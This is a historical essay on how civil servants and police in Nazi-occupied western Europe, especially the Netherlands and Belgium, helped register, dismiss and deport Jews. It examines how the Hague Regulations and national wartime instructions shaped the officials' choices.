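# How civil servants and police carried out Nazi occupation policy through routine compliance

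## What did the occupiers need from local officials?

Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940 and the Netherlands, Belgium and France a month later. In March 1944 it also occupied Hungary, until then an ally. In all six countries the Nazi regime tried to seize and deport the Jews, mostly to camps in occupied Poland, where the SS murdered the great majority. More than 200,000 Jews from the Netherlands, Belgium and France alone did not survive.

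Municipal clerks, ministry officials and policemen who had held the same jobs before the invasion did much of the work that led up to the deportation trains. Most of them did not share Nazi beliefs. Routine compliance means carrying out an occupier's orders as ordinary official work, without sharing the occupier's ideology. It was part of administrative collaboration, the wider cooperation of a country's existing administration with the occupier in running the country. Most of that cooperation concerned food, transport and unemployment, and had nothing to do with Jews.

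### The forms of rule

In Poland the Germans pushed the native authorities aside and ruled by terror. In western Europe they wanted public order and factories working for the German war effort, so they set up supervisory administrations, in which the country's own officials carried on with daily business under German supervision. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller draw this contrast in *General Introduction Part II*, a comparison of France, Belgium and the Netherlands for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI). The opposite of supervisory administration is direct administration, in which the occupier runs the native offices itself. Mazur (1997), in *Organisationsstrukturen der deutschen Besatzungsverwaltungen in Frankreich, Belgien und den Niederlanden*, a thesis on the German occupation authorities, found a mixture of the two in all three countries. The Germans mostly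 supervised at the local and provincial level and intervened more at the centre, above all in the Netherlands.

The Netherlands and Norway each had a Reich commissioner, a civilian who answered directly to Hitler. The commissioner in the Netherlands was Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian Nazi with four commissioners-general under him. One of them, Hanns Rauter, also commanded the SS and police and took orders from their chief in Berlin, Heinrich Himmler. Nazi leaders regarded the Dutch as a "Germanic" people whom they could convert and later annex, and the party and the SS had more influence there than in Belgium or France. The Dutch cabinet had fled to London, and the ministries were now run by their secretaries-general, the highest permanent officials, whom the departing government had ordered to stay and work with the occupier.

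The first issue of the German ordinance gazette for occupied Norway, the *Verordnungsblatt für die besetzten norwegischen Gebiete* (1940), sets out the terms for Norwegian officials. On 24 April 1940 Hitler authorised the commissioner, Josef Terboven, to use the Norwegian authorities to carry out his ordinances. Two days later Terboven announced that Norwegian officials had offered their cooperation and would "continue in their offices and perform their duties as before". Cooperation at the highest level did not last. The Norwegian Supreme Court had appointed a council to run the civil administration around Oslo, and Terboven dismissed it on 25 September after talks broke down, according to the Norwegian Government's *Administrative Council in Oslo 1940*.

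Belgium and the occupied north and west of France came under generals, because Germany planned to invade Britain from there. General Alexander von Falkenhausen held the command in Brussels, with Eggert Reeder as head of his administrative staff. In Belgium too, the ministers had gone into exile and the secretaries-general had taken over. In Paris the commander was General Otto von Stülpnagel. EHRI's *Militärbefehlshaber in Frankreich* lists among his duties supervising the prefects, the French state's chief officials in each département. According to INHA, the French institute of art history, the Germans who handled civil matters in France under the generals were usually civilian officials in uniform. German district offices matched the Belgian provinces and French départements, so Belgian and French officials at those levels had a German office above them.

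France also still had its own government, led by Marshal Philippe Pétain from Vichy, in the unoccupied south. Its laws applied in both zones. It wanted as much autonomy as possible in a German-dominated Europe, and it began passing its own anti-Jewish laws in October 1940. German troops occupied the south as well in November 1942.

Denmark kept more of its state than any of these. The king, government, parliament, courts and police remained after the government accepted the occupation, and Neuengamme Memorial's *Denmark under German Occupation* describes the country as officially still sovereign. The two governments dealt with each other through their foreign ministries. In a transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project, a prosecutor told the tribunal that the Germans had established no formal occupation authority there. This arrangement collapsed on 29 August 1943. According to the United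 States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the king, government and parliament stopped functioning, senior officials ran the administration by emergency measures, and the Germans took direct control of the Danish police and military.

In Hungary, the occupiers again worked through the country's own government. The regent, Miklós Horthy, remained head of state after March 1944 and appointed a government acceptable to Berlin. That government used its own police and gendarmerie (the rural police) against the Jews.

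This variety did not follow a master plan. Richard Evans, reviewing Mark Mazower's *Hitler's Empire* in the London Review of Books, writes that the Germans had no coherent idea of how their conquests would serve their global purposes.

### How few Germans there were

The occupiers were short of people. The Germans administered France, a country of some forty million, with 1,500 Nazis and 6,000 policemen, according to the historian Tony Judt's count in a *New Yorker* review quoted in *From Louis Menard’s “From the Ashes”* (Granneman, 2006). EHRI puts the German police at about 7,400 in France, 4,700 in the Netherlands and 1,800 in Belgium, where most were military police under the army's command. The French police had about 100,000 men, 30,000 of them in the Paris region.

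Describing the occupiers as "few" needs some qualification. The counts leave out the German troops in each country, and the proportion of German police varied. The Netherlands, with just under nine million people, had one German policeman for roughly every 1,900 inhabitants, while France had one for every 5,400. The commissioner's office there was also large, with 1,596 officials in 1941 and 2,000 a year later. Judt counts the Netherlands among the countries where a very small staff was enough, whereas Mazur sees the same staff as a sign that the Germans meant to control the country closely. Both can be right, because two thousand people can closely supervise ministries and big cities but cannot run the population register of every town.

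The Germans lacked local knowledge as well as manpower. Mazur draws on the sociologist Cornelius Lammers, who studied how one organisation controls others in an occupied country. The controllers get most of the detailed information they need from the people they control. If they bully those people, they may face delays, missing information or quiet evasion, and their own superiors will blame them for the disorder. They therefore have a reason to keep local officials willing, and occasionally to argue the locals' case to Berlin.

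Reeder behaved much as Lammers would predict. In July 1942 he and Himmler agreed to exempt the roughly 4,000 Jews with Belgian citizenship from deportation for the time being, because Reeder wanted to avoid protests from the Belgian authorities and population. The theory fits the top of the German system less well because, as Mazur points out, Lammers assumes a leadership with a single set of aims, while the army, the party and the SS were rivals.

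France probably shows most clearly how much the occupiers depended on local officials. When Vichy suspended large-scale arrests in September 1942, the German police chiefs restrained their own anti-Jewish section, and it could not fill any of the thirty trains already set aside for October.

Senior officials in Belgium and the Netherlands had their own reasons to stay. The war had cut both countries off from their overseas markets, so their economies depended on Germany, and the officials feared that native fascists would take any post they left empty. Staying gave them some leverage, but they could still lose their posts. In Belgium, Gerard Romsée, a Flemish collaborator, became secretary-general of the interior in March 1941. Most of the Dutch secretaries-general resigned or lost their posts after the Amsterdam strike of February 1941, in which workers protested against the violent mass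 arrest of Jewish men. But the occupiers could not replace tens of thousands of clerks and constables in the same way.

### From decree to train

The persecution began with a definition of who was Jewish. The occupier wrote it in Belgium and the Netherlands, while Vichy wrote its own. Schram's *A ghetto without walls* details the Belgian ordinance of 28 October 1940, which counted anyone with at least three Jewish grandparents as a Jew. People with two were counted if they belonged to the Jewish faith. Police could not use the definition until someone had matched it to names and addresses, which was the town hall's job.

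Belgian municipalities therefore opened a special register, and every Jew over fifteen had to report and ask to be entered in it. Clerks recorded each person's address, occupation, nationality and religion, and the same details for their spouse, children, parents and grandparents. Some offices also filled out forms for children under fifteen, which the ordinance did not require. From February 1941, Reeder had copies of the registers sent to German services, and he was pleased with how thorough the Belgian work was. French authorities registered the Jews of France in 1940 and 1941.

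In the Netherlands, the inspectorate of population registers in The Hague kept a central file. By 27 August 1941 it held 160,820 entries, according to a document from the time reproduced on Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-education site. The inspectorate classed 140,552 of these people as Jews and the rest as half-Jews or quarter-Jews. Registering people with a single Jewish grandparent went beyond the categories used in Germany, according to the site. The total appeared in the minutes of the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where senior German officials discussed the deportation of Europe's Jews.

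The occupiers needed no special apparatus to dismiss Jews from their jobs, because employers could do it. In 1940, Dutch public employees stated on a form called the Aryan declaration whether they had Jewish ancestry, so their departments knew whom to remove. In Belgium, Jews had to leave the civil service, the courts, the press and non-Jewish schools by the end of that year. Only about a hundred Belgian citizens lost their posts, because most Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants.

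The Germans, however, handled most seizures of businesses themselves. In Belgium and the Netherlands, German agencies carried out the seizures. In France, they competed with a French office, the Commissariat Général aux Questions Juives, because Vichy wanted to keep the proceeds in French hands.

After registering Jews, officials marked their identity cards. On 29 July 1941 Romsée, at German request, instructed Belgian municipalities to stamp "Jood-Juif" in red on Jews' cards. Dutch cards carried a "J". From then on, an ordinary identity check or a visit to collect ration coupons could end in arrest. Any Dutch constable could recognise a Jew from the card without knowing anything about Nazi racial law.

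Jews were then isolated through curfews, separate schools and limits on where they could live. In Belgium they had to be at their registered address from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. and could settle only in Antwerp, Brussels, Liège or Charleroi. In the Netherlands, lower-ranking civil servants helped send unemployed Jewish men to labour camps in the spring of 1942. That October the Germans emptied the camps and rounded up the men's families, more than 12,000 people in all, and deported almost all of them within the month.

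At this stage the occupiers also used bodies outside the native state, forcing Jewish communities to run associations under German or Vichy supervision. In March 1942 the Belgian association had to carry out a new census, provide one copy of each form for the Gestapo, and arrange the files by city, street and house number.

The role of local police in arrests differed between countries. In Paris in July 1942, French police arrested almost 13,000 people using lists drawn from French files. EHRI estimates that at least 61 per cent of the Jews of France who died had come into German hands through the regular French police or had died in French-run internment camps. Dutch regular police made about 24 per cent of the arrests that led to deportation from the Netherlands. In Belgium, the authorities and regular police had a direct part in about 17 per cent. The rest answered written call-up orders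 or were caught by German police, native Nazi units and paid informers. The occupiers could therefore make many of the arrests themselves, though this took manpower and disturbed public calm, but they had no such substitute for the registers.

The Germans held arrested Jews in transit camps until a train was ready. These camps were Westerbork in the Netherlands, an army barracks at Mechelen in Belgium, and Drancy outside Paris. Adolf Eichmann's department in Berlin ordered the trains. In June 1942 he planned to deport 40,000 Jews from France, 40,000 from the Netherlands and 10,000 from Belgium. The national railways carried the transports over their own lines.

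Norwegian and Hungarian police and registration offices did similar work much faster. In Denmark, the Germans had taken none of the earlier steps when they moved to arrest the Jews in the autumn of 1943.

### Compliance, conviction and coercion

An official might have stamped a card because he was a Nazi, because he feared for his life, or because it was part of his daily work. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether he shared the occupiers' aims and what would have happened if he had refused.

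Ideological collaborators supported much or all of the Nazi program. The Dutch Nazi party, the NSB, offered to work with the Germans in the hope of governing. In *Zur Kollaboration der Niederländer mit der deutschen Besatzungsmacht 1940-1945*, Hirschfeld treats this fascist collaboration separately from administrative collaboration and argues that it was the only real political collaboration in the occupied Netherlands. Many secretaries-general cooperated partly to keep ideological collaborators out of office.

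Mazur distinguishes genuine collaboration from coercion, in which an occupier uses its superior power to extort cooperation. In Antwerp in the summer of 1942, for instance, the German security police forced the city police to help with roundups.

Real cases do not always fit one kind of collaboration. A Paris constable who arrested a Jewish family in July 1942 was obeying French superiors, under a French government that had its own anti-Jewish programme. His compliance could be routine even though the policy was not. The Belgian clerk who filled out forms for small children had no order to do so, but nothing suggests that he was a Nazi. Sometimes one kind of collaboration gave way to another. Dutch regular police began house-to-house arrests in September 1942, and within weeks so many had grown reluctant that the Germans brought in special units of Dutch Nazis.

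A large group of officials neither shared the occupiers' aims nor acted at gunpoint. Competing explanations for their compliance include careerism and role obedience. Careerist officials complied to keep or advance their post, income or institution. Officials acting from role obedience complied because they saw obedience as part of the office and left responsibility to their superiors. Hirschfeld leans towards role obedience for the Dutch police. He argues that most of them acted less from ideological sympathy than from discipline and habits of subordination, with opportunism added in some cases.

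Legalism means treating an order as binding because it has legal form, whatever it commands. Hirschfeld finds something close to this higher up, in the strongly formalistic outlook shared by the secretaries-general and the judges of the Dutch Supreme Court. He writes that this outlook led the secretaries-general to disregard the political and human consequences of their orders on the Aryan declaration.

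## What did law and standing instructions tell officials to do?

Dutch and Belgian officials already had written rules for an occupation when the Germans arrived in May 1940. The Hague Regulations, the 1907 international rules on land war, bound both countries and set the powers and duties of an occupier. Both governments had also drawn up their own instructions in the 1930s, based largely on the Hague text. Bakker writes in *Boekhouders van de Holocaust*, a history of Dutch officials' part in the persecution, that secretaries-general and provincial and local administrators thought the occupier was entitled to impose the registration of Jews.

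French officials had less need of the Hague Regulations to justify obeying, because many of their orders came from a French government. Hardly anyone asked whether that government's acts were law. The administrative courts refused to review them, using criteria that dated from the republic. Baruch, in *Faire des choix*, a volume on officials under dictatorships, mentions a single law professor who taught his Paris students in 1941 that a Vichy "law" was in substance only a decree signed by Pétain.

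### The Hague Regulations

Under the Regulations, an occupier holds power in fact but not by right. It must keep the country running until the war is over, and in return it can expect the inhabitants and their officials to behave correctly. *La convention de La Haye, la collaboration administrative en Belgique* (Van Goethem 2006) points out that the Regulations have no concept of civil resistance, because fighting was the business of soldiers. According to *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend* (Bakker 2020), this suited the Dutch secretaries-general, who agreed with the Germans on "loyal cooperation and no resistance". Bakker adds that the Regulations allowed the Dutch authorities to combat resistance.

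Officials relied most on article 43. It requires an occupier who has taken over the legal government's powers to do what it can to restore and ensure public order and public life, "while respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country". Public life includes traffic, schools, employment and food supply, so a clerk who kept a ration office open was doing what the drafters intended.

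Article 46 requires the occupier to respect the inhabitants' family honour and rights, lives, private property, and religious belief and worship, and forbids the confiscation of private property. Unlike article 43, it makes no exception for cases of absolute necessity.

Articles 52 and 53 cover what an occupying army may take. Under Article 52, it may demand goods and services from towns and inhabitants, but only for its own needs and in proportion to the country's resources. It must pay or give a receipt, and may not make people take part in military operations against their own country. Under Article 53, it may seize state property useful for military operations, including means of transport. It may also take privately owned transport equipment, but must return it and settle compensation when peace comes. A German general who wanted Belgian railway wagons to move his troops could therefore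 cite the Regulations, but neither article provides for using the wagons to remove civilians.

The idea that an occupier must protect people in their ordinary lives is older than the Hague rules of 1907. The foreword to *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* quotes an American order from the war with Spain in 1898, which required the commander to protect inhabitants "in their homes, in their employments, and in their personal and religious rights". In the book, Raphael Lemkin (1944), the Polish lawyer who coined the word genocide, concluded that the Germans ignored the Hague limits and used legal form merely as a means of administrative coercion. He had the advantage of writing late in the war, but his evidence consisted largely of the occupiers' own laws and decrees, which local officials had been reading since 1940.

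### How article 43 became a duty to obey

Article 43 is addressed to the occupier and does not order local officials to do anything. Belgian judges derived a duty for officials from it during the First World War, when Germany occupied most of their country. On 20 May 1916 the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court, ruled on a German ordinance that set up administrative tribunals of a kind unknown in Belgian law. The judges reasoned that because the Belgian parliament had approved the Hague convention by statute in 1910, an official who carried out a German ordinance issued under article 43 was obeying a Belgian statute, even if the ordinance contradicted another Belgian statute. Every official had to help apply such ordinances as far as his own duties went.

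The court also held that Belgian judges could not examine whether the occupier had stayed within article 43. This made the duty almost unlimited, since only the Germans could decide what they were allowed to order. Critics strongly attacked this point, and the court abandoned it in December 1918, a month after the war ended. The rest of the reasoning survived, and Van Goethem calls it the maximalist reading, under which officials must cooperate within the convention even when a measure breaks national law.

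The same occupation also produced a narrower view. In March 1916 the Brussels prosecutors released a man whom the Germans wanted, probably for anti-German activity. Barthélémi Jottrand, a senior prosecutor, defended the release in a letter to the German governor-general, Moritz von Bissing. He argued that officials stayed in post to serve the population, not the occupier, and that their oath to the king forbade them to hand over fellow citizens wanted for political or military reasons. In October von Bissing accepted exceptions for clearly military or political cases. Officials in 1940 therefore inherited both views, along with a precedent for a German governor making a concession.

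At first the maximalist reading prevailed. On 5 June 1940 Reeder told the Belgian secretaries-general that he would work within the Hague Regulations. A week later they agreed to a protocol recognising that German ordinances issued within that framework had to be carried out like Belgian laws. The condition had force only if a Belgian official was prepared to tell the Germans that an ordinance fell outside that framework. In the Netherlands, Seyss-Inquart empowered the secretaries-general on 21 June to take the measures needed for public order and public life, which is nearly the wording of article 43.

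### The Belgian rules

Three Belgian texts set out how officials should behave, and the oldest had little to do with occupation. The Ministère de la Défense nationale's *Loi concernant les devoirs des fonctionnaires en temps de guerre* (5 March 1935) required everyone in public service to devote all their activity to their superiors' orders once the army mobilised. Anyone who left his post without permission faced a month to a year in prison. The government had explained the law's purpose in the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi concernant les devoirs des fonctionnaires en temps de guerre* (1934), saying that in a defensive war every citizen belonged entirely to his country, and that magistrates, notaries and mayors had a particularly strict duty.

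None of the law's five articles mentions occupation, an omission that members of parliament had noticed. Hubin (1934), in *Projets de loi concernant les devoirs des fonctionnaires en temps de guerre*, reported for the committee that this bill and two related ones could apply only while the country was free of the enemy. He wrote that an occupier's power to administer could not release anyone from his duty to the legitimate government. He also reported a suspicion that it was slightly absurd for a treaty to grant an invader a right of administration that the invader could extend indefinitely. The committee asked for legislation as clear and precise as possible.

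The civil mobilisation booklet of 1936 went to every official and contained the full text of the Hague Regulations. Page 16 dealt with conduct towards the enemy. Officials were to offer no resistance, and those ordered to stay were to be guided by articles 42 to 56 of the Regulations. If the occupier demanded it, they could promise in writing to work loyally and do nothing to harm its administration. But they had to stop working if the occupier tried to impose acts "incompatible with their duties of fidelity towards the fatherland". In that case they were to consult their superiors and follow their written orders. A law that parliament passed on 10 May 1940, the day of the invasion, obliged nearly all officials and magistrates to stay in place under an occupation.

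It is unclear how many people knew page 16. Chantal Kesteloot and Bénédicte Rochet, in Baruch's volume, doubt that every official who received the booklet had read and absorbed it. Some senior men certainly had. On 1 July 1940 Jean Vossen, Romsée's predecessor as secretary-general of the interior, learned that the Germans wanted gendarmes in Charleroi to search homes for firearms. He listed the Belgian laws this would break and said that he would leave office, as his booklet required, if the order stood. The Germans dropped the order. Van Goethem sees this as an example of the minimalist reading, under which a Belgian official does nothing that would break Belgian criminal law. Vossen later lost his post after refusing to sign a decree on replacing mayors.

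The rule about written orders was meant to settle doubtful cases. In Van Goethem's view, a written order freed the subordinate from criminal liability, so a superior had to put his name to the decision. But this worked only if the superior answered. In June 1941, after the invasion of the Soviet Union, gendarmes at Seraing hesitated to arrest communists for the Sipo-SD, the German security police and SS security service. Von Falkenhausen responded in a letter of 24 July that Belgian police had to carry out his decisions even without any basis in Belgian law, but that German police would make an arrest if the Belgians had scruples about it.

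Romsée and his colleague at the justice ministry, Gaston Schuind, passed this letter down "for information", without comment. In August the gendarmerie commander, Colonel Oscar Dethise, asked both of them for written orders and cited page 16. Neither replied. If Romsée had added "and direction", the letter would have become an instruction. Because he did not, every subordinate was still free to refuse. Van Goethem compares the method to Pontius Pilate washing his hands. Anyone who made the arrests also lacked the written order that would have protected him.

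### The Dutch 1937 Instructions

The Dutch government also learned from Belgium's experience in the First World War. In May 1937 the cabinet adopted the 1937 Instructions, its guidance to civil servants on how to act after an enemy invasion. The government kept them secret, unlike the Belgian booklet, and sent them to the ministries, the queen's commissioners in the provinces and the mayors of 1,054 municipalities. According to Bakker (2020), in *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering*, most recipients looked at them only after the capitulation and read them with some surprise. Constables and counter clerks had probably never seen them.

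Officials did hear the government's order to stay and cooperate, which Prime Minister Dirk Jan de Geer gave in a radio speech from London on 20 May 1940. Kennis van de Overheid's *Ambtenaar in oorlogstijd* (2020) describes how this left them with the moral question of where cooperation ended and collaboration began.

Article 1 of the Instructions required officials to stay in their posts in the interest of the population and do their work as well as possible, unless staying would benefit the enemy much more than their own people. Article 7 repeated the Hague bans on murder and plunder and the duty to respect family ties, religious belief and worship. Article 20 prohibited evacuations that amounted to deportation on a fairly large scale, whether to punish or coerce the inhabitants or to put them to work elsewhere. The Instructions had thirty-one articles, but officials mostly quoted the first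 half of article 1.

Many officials later objected that the Instructions were vague and had not foreseen anti-Jewish measures. Bakker rejects this, arguing that the Instructions covered the whole population, including Jews. Measures that only harmed Jewish citizens did not benefit the Dutch people, so they failed the test in article 1, and they also violated the constitution and the Hague Regulations.

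Bakker is clearly right about deportation, which article 20 mentions by name. Article 1 is harder to use in this way, because it concerns whether an official should stay in his post, but Bakker applies it to individual measures. A mayor who organised the food supply and expected a Dutch Nazi to succeed him could honestly believe that staying did more good than harm, even if one of his tasks was indefensible. This argument justifies keeping the post, but it justifies carrying out the task only if he would have lost the post by refusing.

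Dutch officials below the rank of mayor customarily passed the problem up to their superiors. Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general of the interior, held that a junior official who disagreed with an order should cover himself by referring to his superior. This resembled the guidance on page 16 of the Belgian booklet, though Frederiks's advice, as Bakker quotes it, does not mention a written order.

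The government in exile did not explicitly ban help with the persecution until October 1943, when it endorsed a commentary on the Instructions over the radio. Senior officials who had been dismissed from their posts had written the commentary in the occupied country, and its article 8 forbade all cooperation. The commentary supports Bakker's reading of the Instructions. It also suggests that people who wanted officials to refuse thought the original text was not explicit enough. The broadcasts had no effect, and by Bakker's count the Germans deported another 16,000 Jews after them.

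### Reading an order to register Jews

The German Ordinance 6/1941 required people in the Netherlands who were "wholly or partly of Jewish blood" to register by handing in a form at the town hall and paying a fee of one guilder. The form asked whether they had belonged to a Jewish congregation on 9 May 1940 and how many Jewish grandparents they had. Clerks checked the answers against the population register. In March 1941 an Amsterdam orphanage handed in a form for Hans, a twelve-year-old German boy, with "unknown" as the answer to both questions. An official crossed this out and recorded him as a member of the congregation with four Jewish grandparents. Hans was one of a hundred boys from the orphanage whom the SS murdered at Sobibor in 1943.

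A clerk who wanted to justify carrying out the order could reasonably start by citing article 43. Town halls already kept a card on every inhabitant, and keeping registers is an ordinary part of public life. The ordinance came from the authority in power and had the proper form. A Belgian clerk could also cite the ruling of 1916 and the protocol of June 1940.

The rest of article 43 gave a Belgian clerk less justification for helping to register Jews. There was no disorder that registering people by ancestry would have remedied, and nothing "absolutely prevented" the Germans from respecting laws that treated citizens equally. A clerk who knew the case law also could not argue that the occupier alone judged the article's limits, because the Court of Cassation had abandoned that view in 1918. Van Goethem classes help with the persecution as illegal collaboration and a manifest breach of the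 convention. Kesteloot and Rochet agree that registration violated both the convention and the Belgian constitution.

To judge whether the registration of Jews violated Article 46, officials had to consider its purpose. Someone who read the article only as a list of forbidden acts might have seen no violation, since filling out a form takes nobody's life or property. But the form sorted people by their grandparents' religion, and its use was not hard to guess. In Belgium the registration order came on the same day as the order removing Jews from public posts, and in the Netherlands it came after Jews in such posts had been suspended. Officials could not have foreseen the death camps, which did not yet exist, but they could see that the occupier was taking away Jews' livelihoods and now wanted a complete list of Jews.

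Articles 52 and 53 did not require officials to comply with orders to record, for example, how many Jewish grandparents a schoolboy had. An army may requisition services for its own needs, and it did not need this information.

The 1937 Instructions did not mention registers. Because the order singled people out by religion, Article 7 gave a Dutch mayor a ground for objecting, though not a clear one. He could fairly have concluded that the order was doubtful and that he should protest or ask for a ruling. It would have been much harder to conclude that the Instructions required him to carry it out.

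The Belgian booklet offered a clearer procedure. The clerk had to ask whether the task was compatible with fidelity to his country, and his oath of office bound him to its constitution and laws. He may have felt that this fidelity did not extend to recent immigrants, as most Jews in Belgium were. But the booklet also required him to follow Article 46, which protects the inhabitants of occupied territory whatever their nationality. He should therefore have asked for a written order. His superiors might well have told him to go ahead, because the secretaries-general, after taking advice from the Council of Legislation, settled on a policy of passive execution. Under this policy, officials could apply German anti-Jewish orders but not draft them or take the initiative.

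The rules were much less ambiguous by the summer of 1942. Belgian policemen who did not want to make arrests could cite von Falkenhausen's letter. In the Netherlands, the Germans announced that the Jews were being sent to work in Germany. Article 20 of the Instructions prohibited deportation for that purpose, so even a mayor who believed this cover story had good reason to refuse.

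## How did Dutch officials and police take part?

On 17 May 1940, two days after the capitulation, Max Hirschfeld, who ran the trade ministry, told the German consul-general in Amsterdam that he and his fellow secretaries-general were ready to cooperate loyally. Their only condition was that they would not work under a member of the NSB, according to Wynia's Week's *Nederlandse ambtenaren voerden de Jodenvervolging nauwgezet uit*. This put no limit on what the officials themselves might have to do, and the Germans had no difficulty with it because experienced officials were more useful to them than party men.

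A week later the secretaries-general began to act as a college that more or less replaced the cabinet. Bervoets (2014), in *Inventaris van het archief van het College van Secretarissen-Generaal, 1901-1944*, notes that it never had a cabinet's power, because Hitler, Seyss-Inquart and their delegates took the most important decisions. Presser (1965), in *Ondergang*, used the college's minutes to follow its handling of Jewish officials almost week by week. Presser was a Jewish schoolteacher in Amsterdam in 1940 and lost his post as a result of these decisions.

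### The ban on appointments

On 12 August 1940 the college heard that the Germans had rejected a candidate for the pilotage service because his wife was "not Aryan". Some members wanted to take a stand. The chairman, Aarnout Snouck Hurgronje of foreign affairs, thought official steps undesirable but wanted to insist that the Germans impose such exclusions by ordinance. An ordinance would have given the exclusion a legal form without preventing it.

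On 28 August, Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner-general for administration and justice, issued a general order instructing the college to stop appointing or promoting anyone of Jewish blood, even to honorary posts. The ban applied to anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies* describes the instruction as oral and secret. Presser calls it a letter and quotes a few words of its German text, so Wimmer probably put it in writing at some point.

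Two days later the college agreed to reply that it would have to accept the decision but did so reluctantly, since the Netherlands had no "Jewish question". It also warned that too many people would have to know about the measure for it to stay secret, and that this would irritate the population.

On 4 September the members noticed that they had left out their best argument, article 5 of the constitution, which made every Dutch citizen eligible for every public office. Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general of the interior, disagreed with the others about how broadly to read it, but the majority concluded that they could not cooperate with the instruction "in this form". Someone then found article 176, which gave members of all religions an equal claim to public office, and the college decided to approach Wimmer again.

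This was probably the firmest position the college took that year, and it did not last the month. On 10 September a section head in Frederiks's own ministry wrote to a senior German official, suggesting that the new Dutch rules follow as closely as possible the definition of a Jew in the Nuremberg Laws, Germany's racial laws of 1935. Eight days later Frederiks told Wimmer that the ministries needed guidelines on who had Jewish blood, and enclosed a set he had sent to his colleagues.

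On 30 September Frederiks signed the circular that put the ban into effect. It went to the provincial executives, who had to pass it on to bodies as small as the boards of fen polders. The ban also covered private institutions in which the state had a share, and all schools except those with only Jewish pupils. It extended to anyone with a Jewish husband or wife, and an official who married a Jew would lose his post immediately. Frederiks cited Wimmer's instruction in the opening line, but the rest of the document was Dutch, including the signature. In Amsterdam and The Hague, the copies sent to lower offices bore the names of the town clerks, S.J. van Lier and J.J. Boasson. Both were Jewish, and some Jewish officials found this reassuring.

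### The Aryan declaration

To apply the ban, the ministries had to know who was Jewish. The circular recommended that people state whether they and their spouses were of Jewish blood. Under its definition, someone was not of Jewish blood if, to his own knowledge, none of his four grandparents had ever belonged to the Jewish community. On 3 October a second circular called for complete lists by 1 November. Offices with no Jewish staff had to report that as well.

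Every public employee, from department heads to unpaid trainee teachers, received one copy of form A, for "Aryans", and two of form B, for everyone else. Amsterdam sent the forms to its public schools on 18 October, to be returned by the 26th. People who filled out form B also had to give their income, their assets and the names of their parents and grandparents, according to *Ariërverklaring overheidspersoneel*. The ban on appointments did not require information about Jewish teachers' assets.

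By 30 October the returned forms had identified 2,535 Jews in public service. According to Bakker, fewer than ten of more than 200,000 officials refused to sign. Presser mentions a Christian school in The Hague where the whole teaching staff refused, and the Amsterdam Lyceum, which never handed in its forms. These cases fit Bakker's count only if he left out the staff of private schools, but refusal was extremely rare even if they are included.

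For most people, Form A was a true statement about their own family, and signing it did them no harm. A Christian education organisation told members who asked for advice that they also gave their religion in the census every ten years. A Jewish official at the finance ministry begged a colleague to sign, because a refusal would only make things harder for the Jews. One secretary-general said after the war that he regretted signing, and that doing so had been "a bit" in the atmosphere of the time.

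Some people were more suspicious. The finance official whose Jewish colleague had begged him to sign wrote at the time that they would one day be deeply ashamed of their conduct. The theologian J. Koopmans argued in a pamphlet, *Bijna te laat!* ("Almost too late!"), that those who had already filled out the declaration forms were to some extent complicit. He wrote that the Jews would lose their posts and then their lives. Tens of thousands of copies of the pamphlet circulated.

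At Leiden University, the professors who intended to refuse agreed to hold out if at least 25 of them remained. Only 18 did, so they signed too. Sixty professors put their names to a protest by the international lawyer B.M. Telders. R.P. Cleveringa, the dean of law, later admitted that signing had been wrong and naive. He traced the uncertainty at Leiden to the "hesitant silence" of the Supreme Court.

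Telders had urged the court to put the principle above expediency and formalism, but the justices filled out their forms. Cleveringa later wished the court had sent them back blank. In November the Germans removed its president, Lodewijk Visser, because he was Jewish, and the other justices made no public protest. Jansen and Venema, in *De Hoge Raad en de Tweede Wereldoorlog*, write that the court underestimated the danger and afterwards always seemed to react too late. The justices worried that a protest might expose Visser to further measures. A newspaper article quoted by Jansen and Venema says that Visser himself advised his colleagues not to take any action over his removal, though its author did not accept this as an excuse. Visser's advice may explain why the justices kept their posts, but not why they had filled out the forms a month earlier.

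### Removing Jewish colleagues

On 4 November Wimmer ordered the college to remove all Jewish officials from their posts immediately, with continued pay, pending a final settlement. He relied on an ordinance of 13 September that allowed the Germans to depart from existing law on hiring and dismissing public employees. This time the order was based on an ordinance, as Snouck Hurgronje had wanted in August, although the ordinance did not contain the word "Jew".

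On 15 November the college decided to say that Jews were "provisionally relieved" of their duties by order of the Reich commissioner. Three days later it dropped "provisionally". Nine secretaries-general then signed a protest to Seyss-Inquart. They wrote that the order had caused them a serious conflict of conscience, but that they had decided to carry it out because it was a temporary measure to maintain public order and safety. This wording was close to article 43 of the Hague Regulations, but they did not name any disorder that Jewish officials had caused. Seyss-Inquart's office sent a brief acknowledgement on 2 December.

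The Germans told a press conference that permanently removing Jewish officials would exceed an occupier's rights even on the broadest interpretation, but they later made the removal permanent. J.P.A. François, the international lawyer who advised the college, went further than the Germans' stated position. He argued in his handbook that dismissing Jewish officials was not unlawful, because the Nazis' "pathological aversion" to Jews made any cooperation with them impossible.

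Frederiks tried to narrow the order. On 3 December he argued in a long letter that it did not apply to elected town councillors. The Germans replied the next day that many mayors had already read it as including councillors. These mayors had not waited for the ministry's opinion, and their obedience undercut his objection. The college also asked for exceptions for judges and certain professors, without success. Frederiks then proposed to plead for officials who had shown exceptional bravery in the fighting of May 1940, provided they could document it.

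Jewish officials learned of their removal by registered letter, signed by a Dutch official. Presser describes the man who sent his as highly principled. At the Amsterdam telephone exchange, Jewish staff could not enter the room to say goodbye. Open protest began only then, mainly from students in Delft and from Cleveringa in Leiden, and the Germans closed both universities.

Steinmetz (2025), in *De tien van Den Haag*, finds different reasons why the secretaries-general did not resign. The formalists pointed to the wishes of the ministers in London, while more practical men thought of food, work, schools and order in the streets. Both groups also wanted to keep the NSB out of their posts. Since about the 1970s the prevailing view has been that they should have resigned together once it was clear what the Germans were using them for. Steinmetz thinks a joint resignation could have alarmed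 the lower ranks and slowed the deportations, though not stopped them. There is some support for this from 1940, when the Leiden professors were looking to the Supreme Court and one note complained that no leadership had told people not to sign.

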